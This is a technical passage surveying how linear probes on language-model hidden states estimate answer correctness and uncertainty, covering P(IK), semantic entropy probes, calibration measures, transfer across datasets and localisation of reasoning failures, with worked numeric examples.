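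The most direct label for training a probe is whether the model's answer was correct. In *Code Correctness*, the label is whether the model's first program passed the task's automatic tests. Factual answers are harder to grade. Kossen and colleagues graded short answers by their word overlap with a reference answer and had GPT-4 judge longer ones. Any grading mistakes end up in the labels.

A single right answer can also be luck. If a model gets a question right half the time, a label based on one answer is equally likely to be "right" or "wrong", so the best possible prediction is a probability of 0.5.

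P(IK), short for "probability that I know", uses the success rate over many answers instead of a single answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models with up to 52 billion parameters. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. The loss over those 30 copies is lowest when the model predicts two thirds, so the model learns to predict the success rate.

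The prediction is read at the last token of the question, before the model answers. On new questions from TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.864 for separating questions the model got right more than half the time from the rest. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.151. Lower is better, and predicting 0.5 every time gives 0.25.

Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, so their method was not strictly a probe. Training could have created information that the hidden states did not previously contain. Later work often uses the name for a linear layer on a frozen model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* uses it for the success rate measured over 20 samples.

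"Know" is also too strong a word, because a model can answer correctly by chance. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a counterexample in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks a number at random will be right about three quarters of the time.

A classifier could also do well by learning which questions are hard in general. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, pretrained on different data. They looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one model got right.

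| Which model was right | Number of questions | Mean score from A | Mean score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 650 | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 826 | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer itself, but only by about 0.06. Each model was also trained to predict the other's successes. B predicted A's successes as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both, and predicted its own successes better than A did (0.872 against 0.846). P(IK) therefore seems to depend partly on the particular model, but much of it probably reflects how difficult the question is in general.

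P(IK) responds to what is in the prompt. On grade-school arithmetic problems, hints that led towards the right answer raised it. Misleading hints also raised it, but by less, and hints taken from unrelated problems lowered it.

### Semantic entropy as a target

Both of those targets require an answer key. Semantic entropy does not, so Kossen and colleagues could in principle have used any list of questions. They built their probes as follows:

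1. Have the model answer each question once, always taking the most probable token, and save the hidden states.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1, group them by meaning and compute the semantic entropy.
3. Turn the entropies into two classes, "high" and "low".
4. Fit a logistic regression to predict the class, using 2,000 examples for short answers or 1,000 for full sentences.

The third step needs a threshold. They chose the value γ that makes each class as uniform as possible, by minimising the squared distances from the class averages:

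Σ_low (H − H̄_low)² + Σ_high (H − H̄_high)²

If five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.50 and 1.83, the threshold falls between 0.33 and 1.50.

The resulting probes predicted the class with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Some of the highest figures came from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where even probes on early layers of Llama 2 7B did very well. Kossen and colleagues attributed this to the set's many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings. A probe can therefore do well on BioASQ just by recognising the question format.

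A test with added context is more reassuring. Adding a passage that contained the answer raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 26 to 78 per cent and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9 without the passage, also fell, even though the probe had been trained only on examples without passages.

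These probes and correctness probes detected wrong answers about equally well on familiar kinds of question. Their average AUROCs differed by less than 0.03 in all six comparisons. Sampling ten answers worked better than either kind of probe.

A score of 0.9 from a semantic entropy probe means that the model's answers would probably vary a lot, not that there is a 90 per cent chance of error. The probe's training labels are also low for misconceptions that the model repeats in every sample, so the probe learns to miss them. A correctness probe or P(IK) might catch them, because its labels count those answers as wrong.

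### A larger model's confidence

None of the first three targets shows whether a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because the question has many good answers. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these cases for single tokens in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. For example, predicting the word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" requires knowledge, while many words could follow "Vänern is".

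They ran a small and a large model on the same text, mostly Wikipedia articles written after the models' training cutoff, so that the large model could not have memorised them. They kept tokens where the small model was unsure, for example with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. If the large model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If it was in the same range as the small model's, they labelled it aleatoric.

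Restricting the small model's entropy to a narrow range matters because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated over all text. Without the restriction, a probe could predict the large model's confidence from the small model's entropy alone. Ahdritz and colleagues also balanced the two classes and matched them on the preceding token, because entropy is often high after certain tokens, such as a full stop.

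A linear probe on the activations of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.94 when the larger model had 30 billion parameters and 0.93 when it had 65 billion. Thresholding the small model's entropy gave an AUROC of 0.54, so the small model's activations contained much information about the label that its entropy did not.

Those figures exclude every token where the large model's entropy fell between the two cut-offs. With a single cut-off at 1 bit, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from 85 to about 75 per cent. The task is harder still on real text, because the two classes are far from balanced.

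The target is also only a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, because the probe predicts what uncertainty a larger model would resolve, which only partly overlaps with what a web search would resolve. The labels apply to individual tokens, so a token will be labeled epistemic even when the larger model is only more certain about phrasing.

Ahdritz and colleagues tried a method that needs no larger model. They completed a copy of the prompt with one of the small model's own guesses and put it before the original prompt. They expected the model to copy the guess if it lacked a fact and to ignore the guess if it faced an open choice. The lowest entropy across several guesses separated these cases with an AUROC of about 0.7 in the 7B LLaMA. The method failed in the Pythia models, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54, and in LLaMA it depended heavily on a marker that separated the two copies of the prompt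 as if they were different documents.

### From a question to a probability

One of Kadavath and colleagues' questions is "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" To score it, a program runs the model over the question and takes the hidden state at the last token. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but suppose this one has three: 0.8, −1.5 and 0.4. Suppose also that training produced the weights −0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 and a constant of −0.29. The calculation is then:

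w · h + b = −0.72 − 0.75 + 0.24 − 0.29 = −1.52

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.52) = 0.18

The inputs are made up, but the 52-billion-parameter model's actual P(IK) for this question was 18 per cent. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78 per cent, which corresponds to a sum of 1.27.

Running a probe takes almost no computation. A 70-billion-parameter Llama has hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so a probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations, compared with the roughly 140 billion the network needs for every token it processes.

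Now compare this with sampling. Say the question has 20 tokens and a one-sentence answer has 25.

| | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Probe on the question, no answer | 20 |
| Probe, plus one answer for the user | 45 |
| Ten sampled answers, no answer for the user | 270 |
| Ten sampled answers, plus one for the user | 295 |

These totals assume that the program processes the question once and reuses the result. If the user wants an answer anyway, sampling multiplies the work by about 6.6, in line with the five- to tenfold increase reported by Kossen and colleagues. If the goal is to decide whether to answer or search, sampling multiplies the work by 13.5. Sampling also needs a second model to group the answers.

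Labelling 2,000 questions with ten samples each requires generating 20,000 answers before the probe can be trained. Computing semantic entropy directly for 2,000 users' questions would take the same number, so the probe saves computation only after it has been used on about that many users' questions.

### Long answers

A biography might contain 20 facts, three of them wrong, so one label for the whole answer is of little use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) labels tokens instead. It uses web search to identify made-up names, dates and other entities in an answer, and trains linear probes to flag their tokens. Such a probe can give a warning while the model is still writing.

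For Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, a method better suited to short answers. Asking the models about their own long answers gave AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.68, although this worked better on short trivia answers. Entity labels can miss mistakes in an argument, which may not involve a false name or date.

*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes were competitive with sampling methods while using up to 100 times less computation. This reduction is larger than for trivia questions because each extra sample of a long answer takes a lot of computation.

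### Bayesian regressions across layers

A standard probe reads the hidden state at one layer, or at a few layers joined together. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) instead uses how each layer changes the hidden state. For each number in the state, it fits two linear regressions that predict the change at layer l from the whole state at layer l − 1. One uses only questions the model answered correctly (u = 1), and the other only questions it got wrong (u = 0).

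The regressions are Bayesian, so each gives a probability distribution for the change. For a new question, the method checks which of the two makes the observed change more likely:

log [p(change | previous layer, u = 1) / p(change | previous layer, u = 0)]

A positive value means the change looks more like those that lead to right answers. A final regression selects the most useful values and combines them into one score.

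Dakhmouche and colleagues trained the method on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions and tested it on about 14,000 from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The table gives AUROC for three scores. The score in the last column combines the Bayesian regressions with the top answer's probability.

| Model | Probability of the top answer | Probe on raw hidden states | Bayesian regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
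| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 |

The hidden states helped greatly in Qwen3, whose output probabilities were poor, but made little difference in Llama and Ministral. The Bayesian part added less than 0.001 to the ordinary probe's score in every model, probably because the many training examples left little uncertainty about the weights for it to capture.

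For open questions, they dropped the Bayesian part. They had each model answer TriviaQA questions and judge its own answers, then fitted a sparse probe to the activations from this process. The probe scored 0.871 to 0.896, compared with 0.791 to 0.835 for semantic entropy, but it was trained on marked answers, which semantic entropy does not use.

### Labels from self-assessment

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) criticises semantic entropy for measuring disagreement among answers without prompting the model to choose between them. Its method samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and turns the groups into a multiple-choice question, adding "None of the above". An answer's score is the probability that the model assigns to the matching option.

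With eight extra samples, this method had an AUROC of 0.924 to 0.940 on TriviaQA across seven open-weight models, compared with 0.817 to 0.851 for semantic entropy. Two extra samples did nearly as well, at 0.915 to 0.933. Showing the model only its own answer and asking whether it was true gave 0.737 to 0.890, so seeing the alternatives helps.

The comparison may somewhat disadvantage semantic entropy, which depends on variety among the samples. Cao, Kojima and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which produces less variety than the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

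The score can also serve as a label for training a probe, which then needs no samples when in use. They trained one on 70 per cent of their TriviaQA questions, using the hidden state near the end of the answer as input. They added an L1 penalty, α Σ |wⱼ|, which sets many weights to exactly zero, because they reasoned that most of the hidden state has nothing to do with uncertainty. They kept the score as a fraction instead of rounding it to 0 or 1, so the training target for an answer with a score of 0.7 is 0.7.

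On the remaining TriviaQA questions, Cao, Kojima and colleagues' probe, which needs no answer key, had about the same Brier score as one trained on marked answers. It also beat a semantic entropy probe, but Brier score is a poor way to compare those two because a semantic entropy probe is designed to predict whether answers will vary, not the chance of being right.

### When the model gets almost everything right

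Training a correctness probe requires wrong answers, which become scarce as models improve. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) notes that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, rose from under 10 to over 60 per cent within a year. New questions are expensive and may end up in the next model's training data.

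Their solution is to damage a copy of the model until it becomes unsure about easy questions. They tried two kinds of damage. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the attention layers. Unlearning trains the copy to do worse on chosen questions, by changing its weights in the direction that increases the loss. They then fit a probe φ to the damaged copy's hidden states, h′, and label each answer by whether the copy got it right:

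L(φ) = (1/N) Σ BCE(φ(h′(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the first term of the logistic loss. When the probe is used, it takes the original model's hidden states as input and does not change the model's answers. The method can work only if the network represents artificial and real uncertainty similarly.

The amount of damage is also a choice, and by assumption there are no hard questions to test it on. Hager and colleagues pick the amount that makes the probe's predictions on easy questions vary the most.

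The probes were trained on 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions and tested on two hard benchmarks. There were 12 comparisons, covering three models and both benchmarks, with probes read before and after the answer. Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of them and unlearning in 10. The largest improvement was for Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the model answered 24.7 per cent correctly. Dropout lowered the Brier score there from 0.719 to 0.267 when the probe was read before the answer.

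However, predicting 0.5 for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.25, which beats the dropout probe in 8 of the 12 comparisons. Dropout and unlearning also hardly improved the probe's ranking of questions, since AUROC fell with dropout in half the comparisons and with unlearning in eight. The damage mostly keeps the probe from being wildly overconfident. On an easy science benchmark, dropout made the Brier score worse in five of six cases.

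The kind of uncertainty in the training data also matters. Hager and colleagues trained probes on ambiguous or unanswerable questions, which make any model unsure, but those probes did not improve the estimates on hard questions with definite answers.

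## Are probe estimates calibrated, and do they transfer?

A probe's scores may be unreliable as probabilities. For example, answers that score 0.9 may be right much less than 90 per cent of the time. Researchers also tend to test a probe on questions from the dataset they trained it on, although in real use it has to handle whatever people ask.

### Ranking well without being calibrated

Suppose a probe gives 100 answers a score of 0.9, and 70 of them are right. It gives another 100 answers a score of 0.3, and 10 of those are right. AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher, counting ties as half. With 80 right answers and 120 wrong ones, it is 7,800/9,600, or 0.81. The probe ranks the answers well, but both scores are 20 percentage points too high.

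A reliability diagram shows this by sorting answers into bins by score and plotting the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated probe's points lie on the diagonal. This probe's points, (0.9, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.1), lie below it, so the probe is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers n_b in each bin b, out of N in total:

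ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in b − average score in b|

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20 in the example. Small test sets inflate it. If 200 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe will have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between the score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), reflects both calibration and ranking:

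Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The example has a Brier score of 0.19. Changing the scores from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.1 lowers the Brier score to 0.15 but leaves AUROC at 0.81, because the order of the answers stays the same. The Brier score falls by 0.04, which is the square of the 0.20 error in each group.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. A probe that gave all 200 answers a score of 0.4, the overall share of right answers, would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

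A probe only needs to rank answers well to pick out the most doubtful tenth for review, but calibration matters when a program compares the probe's score with a fixed threshold. If an uncaught error is five times as bad as having to run a search, and a search always finds the right answer, the program should search whenever the chance of being right is below 80 per cent. A probe that gives a score of 0.9 when the true chance is 70 per cent would lead the program to skip a search it should run.

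### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Researchers can repair scores after training by passing them through a correcting function. Temperature scaling uses the same idea as the temperature in sampling. It divides the probe's raw output z, the sum before the logistic function, by a constant T:

p′ = σ(z / T)

Every score moves towards 0.5 if T is above 1 and away from it if T is below 1. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled answers not used to train the probe. The method needs few labels because it fits only one number, and it cannot change the ranking of the scores.

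Temperature scaling also can't fix the example, because 0.9 has to move towards 0.5 and 0.3 has to move away from it. The best T is about 1.56, which gives scores of 0.80 and 0.37 and lowers the ECE only from 0.20 to 0.19. Subtracting 1.35 from z corrects both scores exactly. Platt scaling, a related method, can make this correction because it fits a constant as well as a multiplier.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the score rises. It orders the outcomes from lowest score to highest, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. If five answers in that order are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

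On the 200 answers in the example, isotonic regression gives exactly 0.1 and 0.7. But it needs more labels than temperature scaling because, with only a few, it can assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 on almost no evidence, as it does for three of the answers in the five-answer case. The averaging also creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly.

Both methods need labelled answers to the kinds of questions the probe will be used on, because a correction fitted to trivia questions may be wrong for medical ones.

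### A study that varied one choice at a time

Papers on probes often change the input, the training data and the test at once, so it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared these choices separately in *From Signals to Transfer*.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Input | 19 features, from hidden states, token probabilities, attention weights or combinations of these |
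| Layers | The last layer, an average over all layers, or all layers joined together |
| Probe | Linear, a small network with one hidden layer, or a small convolutional network |
| Training set | Different numbers of labelled answers |
| Prompt | Answer only, one sentence of reasoning first, or step-by-step reasoning first |
| Labels | Word overlap with a reference answer, a model that scores factual consistency, or a language model as judge |

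The study did not test each layer separately, so it doesn't show which single layer is best. It covered five open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

The table gives AUROC for six of the features. The "same dataset" column averages over all five models, while the other two columns are for Qwen3 8B only.

| Input to a linear probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
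|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state at the last token and layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Hidden states from all layers, joined | 0.809 | 0.760 | 0.611 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The lookback ratio measures how much each attention head attends to the prompt compared with the answer so far. Internal variance consists of three numbers: two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the average token entropy.

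Simple hidden-state probes were enough when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. No other feature had a higher average AUROC than hidden states averaged over tokens and layers. Joining all the layers didn't help, and more complex probes mainly helped with weak features. Performance was satisfactory with 128 to 256 labelled answers, and more labels added little for the best features. Simple probes also performed fairly well on new datasets in the same format.

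The probes did much worse on new formats, and the lookback ratio did little better than guessing. More complex probes generally transferred worse, probably because they learned more patterns specific to the training data. Internal variance transferred best, perhaps because a probe with three inputs can learn few such patterns.

Internal variance still isn't a safe default, because the ranking of features changed substantially for Gemma 3 12B and the transfer results come from a single training run. Single-number inputs were particularly unstable, because a linear probe on one number learns little more than whether high values indicate right or wrong answers, and that relationship can reverse on another dataset. Token entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.421 on new formats, worse than guessing.

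Calibration was poor even without a change of dataset. The hidden-state probes had an average ECE of 0.22 to 0.27, and internal variance had the lowest, at 0.15. Most of the test sets had about 200 answers, so chance explains some of this error, but probably less than half. The training procedure may also have contributed, because Srey and colleagues decided when to stop training by AUROC on validation data, not by calibration.

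### Prompts and labels

Asking for one sentence of reasoning before the answer generally made the probes worse but didn't make the answers less accurate. Step-by-step reasoning recovered some of the loss. Srey and colleagues suggest that a single sentence adds stock wording without much information about whether the answer is right. For Gemma on competition mathematics, however, reasoning improved both the answers and the probes. Srey and colleagues recommend direct answers as a stable default that takes little compute.

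The source of the labels mattered too. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the language-model judge agreed with a human on 94 of 100 answers, while the main word-overlap measure agreed on only 55. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC, but some of that advantage arose because the judge also labelled the test answers.

### From short answers to long ones

Srey and colleagues then trained probes on about 7,000 answers from all seven datasets and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. For comparison, they trained other probes on 256 claims from biographies. The table gives the average AUROC over eight sets of texts not used to train either kind of probe.

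| Probe | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, trained on biographies | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Last hidden state, trained on the seven datasets | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Internal variance, trained on the seven datasets | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |

These results are all modest, and token entropy, which needs no training, did about as well as the best row. So training on several formats did not make the hidden-state probe general.

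The biography probe for Qwen3 8B performed worse after a small change in the data. Its AUROC was 0.782 on claims from the set of biographies it was trained on, but 0.647 on claims from biographies of other people, written in response to an almost identical prompt. The labels may account for part of this drop, because the judge checked claims against reference texts for the training biographies but had no reference texts for the other sets.

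A probe can also lose its calibration while still ranking claims equally well. The judge marked 33 per cent of Qwen's claims as right in the training biographies and 89 per cent in the texts about books. If only this share changed, a probe calibrated on the biographies would have the same AUROC on the books, but by Bayes' rule the odds of a claim being right would be about 16 times higher at every score. A claim with a score of 0.5 would then have a 94 per cent chance of being right.

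### Correctness looks different for different skills

The drop between formats could mean that a network has no general signal for "this answer is right". Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested this by training probes on each of ten datasets and applying them to the others. Many transferred probes did better than guessing, but few did better than a score computed from the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness in skill-specific ways.

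A simple geometric model shows how this would make a probe fail. In the model, the hidden states of right and wrong answers to one task form two round clouds, and a linear probe measures position along the line between their centres. If the line for another task is at an angle θ to the first, the separation that the probe can detect is multiplied by cos θ. If the clouds are equally well separated in both tasks, an AUROC of 0.82 would fall to 0.68 at 60 degrees and to 0.5, which is chance, at 90 degrees, even though both tasks have a clear signal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

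Question difficulty could also explain the results of *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. As with P(IK), a probe's score might partly reflect how hard a question is in general, and similar tasks would share cues to difficulty, such as how obscure a person is. If there is a common signal, training on a mixture of tasks should help, because it makes cues specific to any one dataset less useful. Srey and colleagues got weak results from mixed training, which suggests that any common signal is hard to find, at least in the last hidden state. However, they changed the answer length and labelling method as well as the task.

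Reading more layers doesn't solve the problem. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that reads the hidden states from every layer and learns which layers to attend to. They report that it stays highly reliable on unfamiliar data, but its AUROC, averaged over 20 pairs of training and test datasets, was between 1.6 per cent lower and 3.6 per cent higher than the best single-layer probe's, depending on the model.

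Their detailed results for Llama 7B, an old model, are worse than the summary suggests. A probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.820 on TriviaQA but 0.574 on questions about cities and countries. For a probe trained on Natural Questions, the figures were 0.866 and 0.558. These are all factual questions, so a probe can fail to transfer even between tasks that need the same broad skill.

### Three kinds of wrong reasoning

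Even within one subject, a model can give a wrong answer for different reasons. It may be unable to solve the problem, may make one fatal mistake, or may fail by chance when another attempt would succeed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) examined whether probes can distinguish these cases in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and about 36,000 hard mathematics problems, with 144,000 reasoning traces from each model.

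To classify a wrong trace, they cut it off at the start and at many later points, and let the model continue from each cut 8 or 16 times. The share of continuations that reach the right answer, p̂ₜ, estimates the chance of success from step t. They then took the highest rate at that step or any later one:

Vₜ* = max (p̂ₜ, p̂ₜ₊₁, …)

A trace counts as recoverable at step t if Vₜ* is above 0.1. Suppose the success rates at six successive cuts are 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0. The trace is still recoverable at the third cut, despite the zero there, because half the continuations from the fourth succeed. It becomes unrecoverable at the fifth.

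This gives three categories:

- In a **capability gap**, the trace is unrecoverable from the start, before the model has written any reasoning.
- In a **PIT**, the trace starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable at some step, for example because of a sign error that the model never corrects.
- In a **near miss**, the trace is recoverable at every cut but still ends in a wrong answer.

Subhnil and colleagues then trained a "confidence probe" to predict whether the final answer was right. The probe is a small transformer that takes in hidden states from two layers at each step of the trace. They counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe's final score for it was 0.5 or higher.

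| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Missed, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 71.7% | 53% | 79.7% |
| PIT | 39% | 71.4% | 38% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 5% | 49.0% | 9% | 46.6% |

Yet the probe was well calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0.014 for the 4B model and 0.024 for the 8B model. Temperature scaling lowered both to about 0.01. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, slightly above the 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only text features.

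A probe can be well calibrated and still miss many errors because most traces were right, about 80 per cent for the smaller model and 83 per cent for the larger. A calibrated probe therefore seldom scores a trace below the 0.5 cutoff. Scoring every trace from the larger model at 0.83 would give an ECE of almost zero and miss every error. A higher cutoff would catch more wrong traces but also flag more correct ones, so the miss rates depend heavily on the cutoff.

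The gap between the categories is more informative. Near misses may get lower scores because the reasoning still looks unsettled at the end, whereas in a PIT the model has committed to a wrong path. If so, the probe partly measures how settled the reasoning is and would tend to miss errors the model makes consistently, much as sampling does.

Some of the gap could come from differences in trace length, problem difficulty, answer position or initial chance of success. After Subhnil and colleagues controlled for these, the miss rate in the 8B model was still 12.5 percentage points higher for PITs than for near misses. In the 4B model, the gap was only 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance for an effect worth counting.

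The pattern also depends on how the probe is trained. A second probe used the same hidden states but was trained, on wrong traces, to predict the success rates of the continuations. In the 8B model, the confidence probe scored a random PIT above a random near miss 76 per cent of the time, while the second probe did so only 40 per cent of the time. The second probe's lower figure makes sense because, by definition, a PIT has almost no successful continuations at the end and a near miss still has some. The two probes also differed in other ways, including which steps they could attend to, so the training targets may not explain the whole reversal. Still, the hidden states evidently contain information about the difference between PITs and near misses that the confidence probe misses.

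Distinguishing capability gaps from PITs was harder. The best classifier used a much wider, sparse recoding of the network's activations. Its AUROC for the 8B model was 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best method that used no activations and 0.646 for the same kind of classifier on ordinary hidden states.

### Finding the step where reasoning fails

A probe would be even more useful if it could identify the step at which a PIT becomes unrecoverable, because a program could then retry from just before that step. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to identify this step from a completed trace and compared it with a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the trace's length. The rule is a strong baseline because these steps tend to come late, at a median of 70 per cent of the way through for the 4B model and 75 per cent for the 8B model.

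For the 4B model, the probe came within two steps of the right place in 46.3 per cent of traces, and the length rule did so in 46.9 per cent. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points with one weighting of the training data, but gave no clear gain with another. The only probe tested on the 8B model was one that predicts success rates. It found the step in 40 to 43 per cent of traces, compared with 50 per cent for the rule.

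A search that uses continuations instead of a probe found the step in 80.4 per cent of traces, checking an average of 6.6 cuts per trace. The comparison is biased in the search's favour, because the search used the same stored continuations that had defined the right answer. In practice, the search would also take a lot of compute, since every cut needs several continuations of up to 4,096 tokens each.

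Noisy labels may partly explain the probes' failure. If a fifth of all continuations from some point would succeed, eight attempts would all fail about 17 per cent of the time, so the unrecoverable step can be labelled in the wrong place. An indexing problem also meant that the stored hidden states came from slightly too early in the text. For about half the traces, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. Subhnil and colleagues did not rerun the tests with corrected positions, so a better probe might still find the step.

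## Do hidden states add anything to the output and the text?

Hidden-state probes mostly failed to beat a simple length rule at finding the step where reasoning goes wrong. Correctness probes may also have simpler substitutes. Every run of an open-weight model already produces token probabilities, and anyone can read the text, so a probe is worth using only if it predicts something that the probabilities and text don't.

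The network computes its hidden states from the text, so with fixed weights they can't contain information that the text lacks, but they can make the text's information easier to extract. Hidden states add something to the output if a probe on them predicts correctness better than a predictor fitted to the output, and they add something to the text if the probe beats a reader that has the same text but not the model's weights.

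### Knowledge that the output misses

*Inside-Out* has the clearest case for hidden states, because it defines what they would have to add. It measures a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks candidate answers to a question:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

For a single question, K equals AUROC except that a tie counts as a failure. K compares answers to the same question, so a score cannot raise it just by tracking how hard the questions are. External scores use only token probabilities, while internal scores can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score has a clearly higher average K than every external one.

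The researchers used questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had a language model mark them, and added the reference answer if it was not among the samples. They tried three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer.

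The table shows three of the scores for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", using Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
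| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

BMW makes an engine called the B58, which probably explains the model's preferred answer. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. The probe scored every answer below 0.5, so a program with that cutoff would reject them all, including the correct ones. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

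The probe had a higher average K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, for example. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma, 48 for Mistral and 14 for Llama. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question, the gap was 12.5 per cent. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

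The practical gain was much smaller. Always taking the most probable token gave the right answer to 21.2 per cent of questions. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3 per cent, and choosing the one the probe ranked highest raised it to 23.7 per cent. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0 per cent.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the probe learned from labelled answers and the external scores did not. The test questions contained none of the people or companies from the training questions, so the probe could not rely on memorised facts about them. It could still have learned what a good answer to this kind of question looks like. Recalibrating a single external score would not have raised its K, because K depends only on how the score ranks the answers, but a trained combination of the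 three might have narrowed the gap. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and the comparison included only three. P(True) beat the other two in every setting, so the size of the gap depends on which external scores are tested.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) has a similar imbalance. It reports that a linear model fitted to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimates economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers do. It also reports that adding a compressed version of the hidden states to standard methods for filling in missing data improved them on every dataset. This second result is more convincing because those methods had also been fitted to data.

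### Why the choice of baseline matters

A weak output score can make hidden states look better than they are. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states with one such score, the log-probability of each candidate answer's text.

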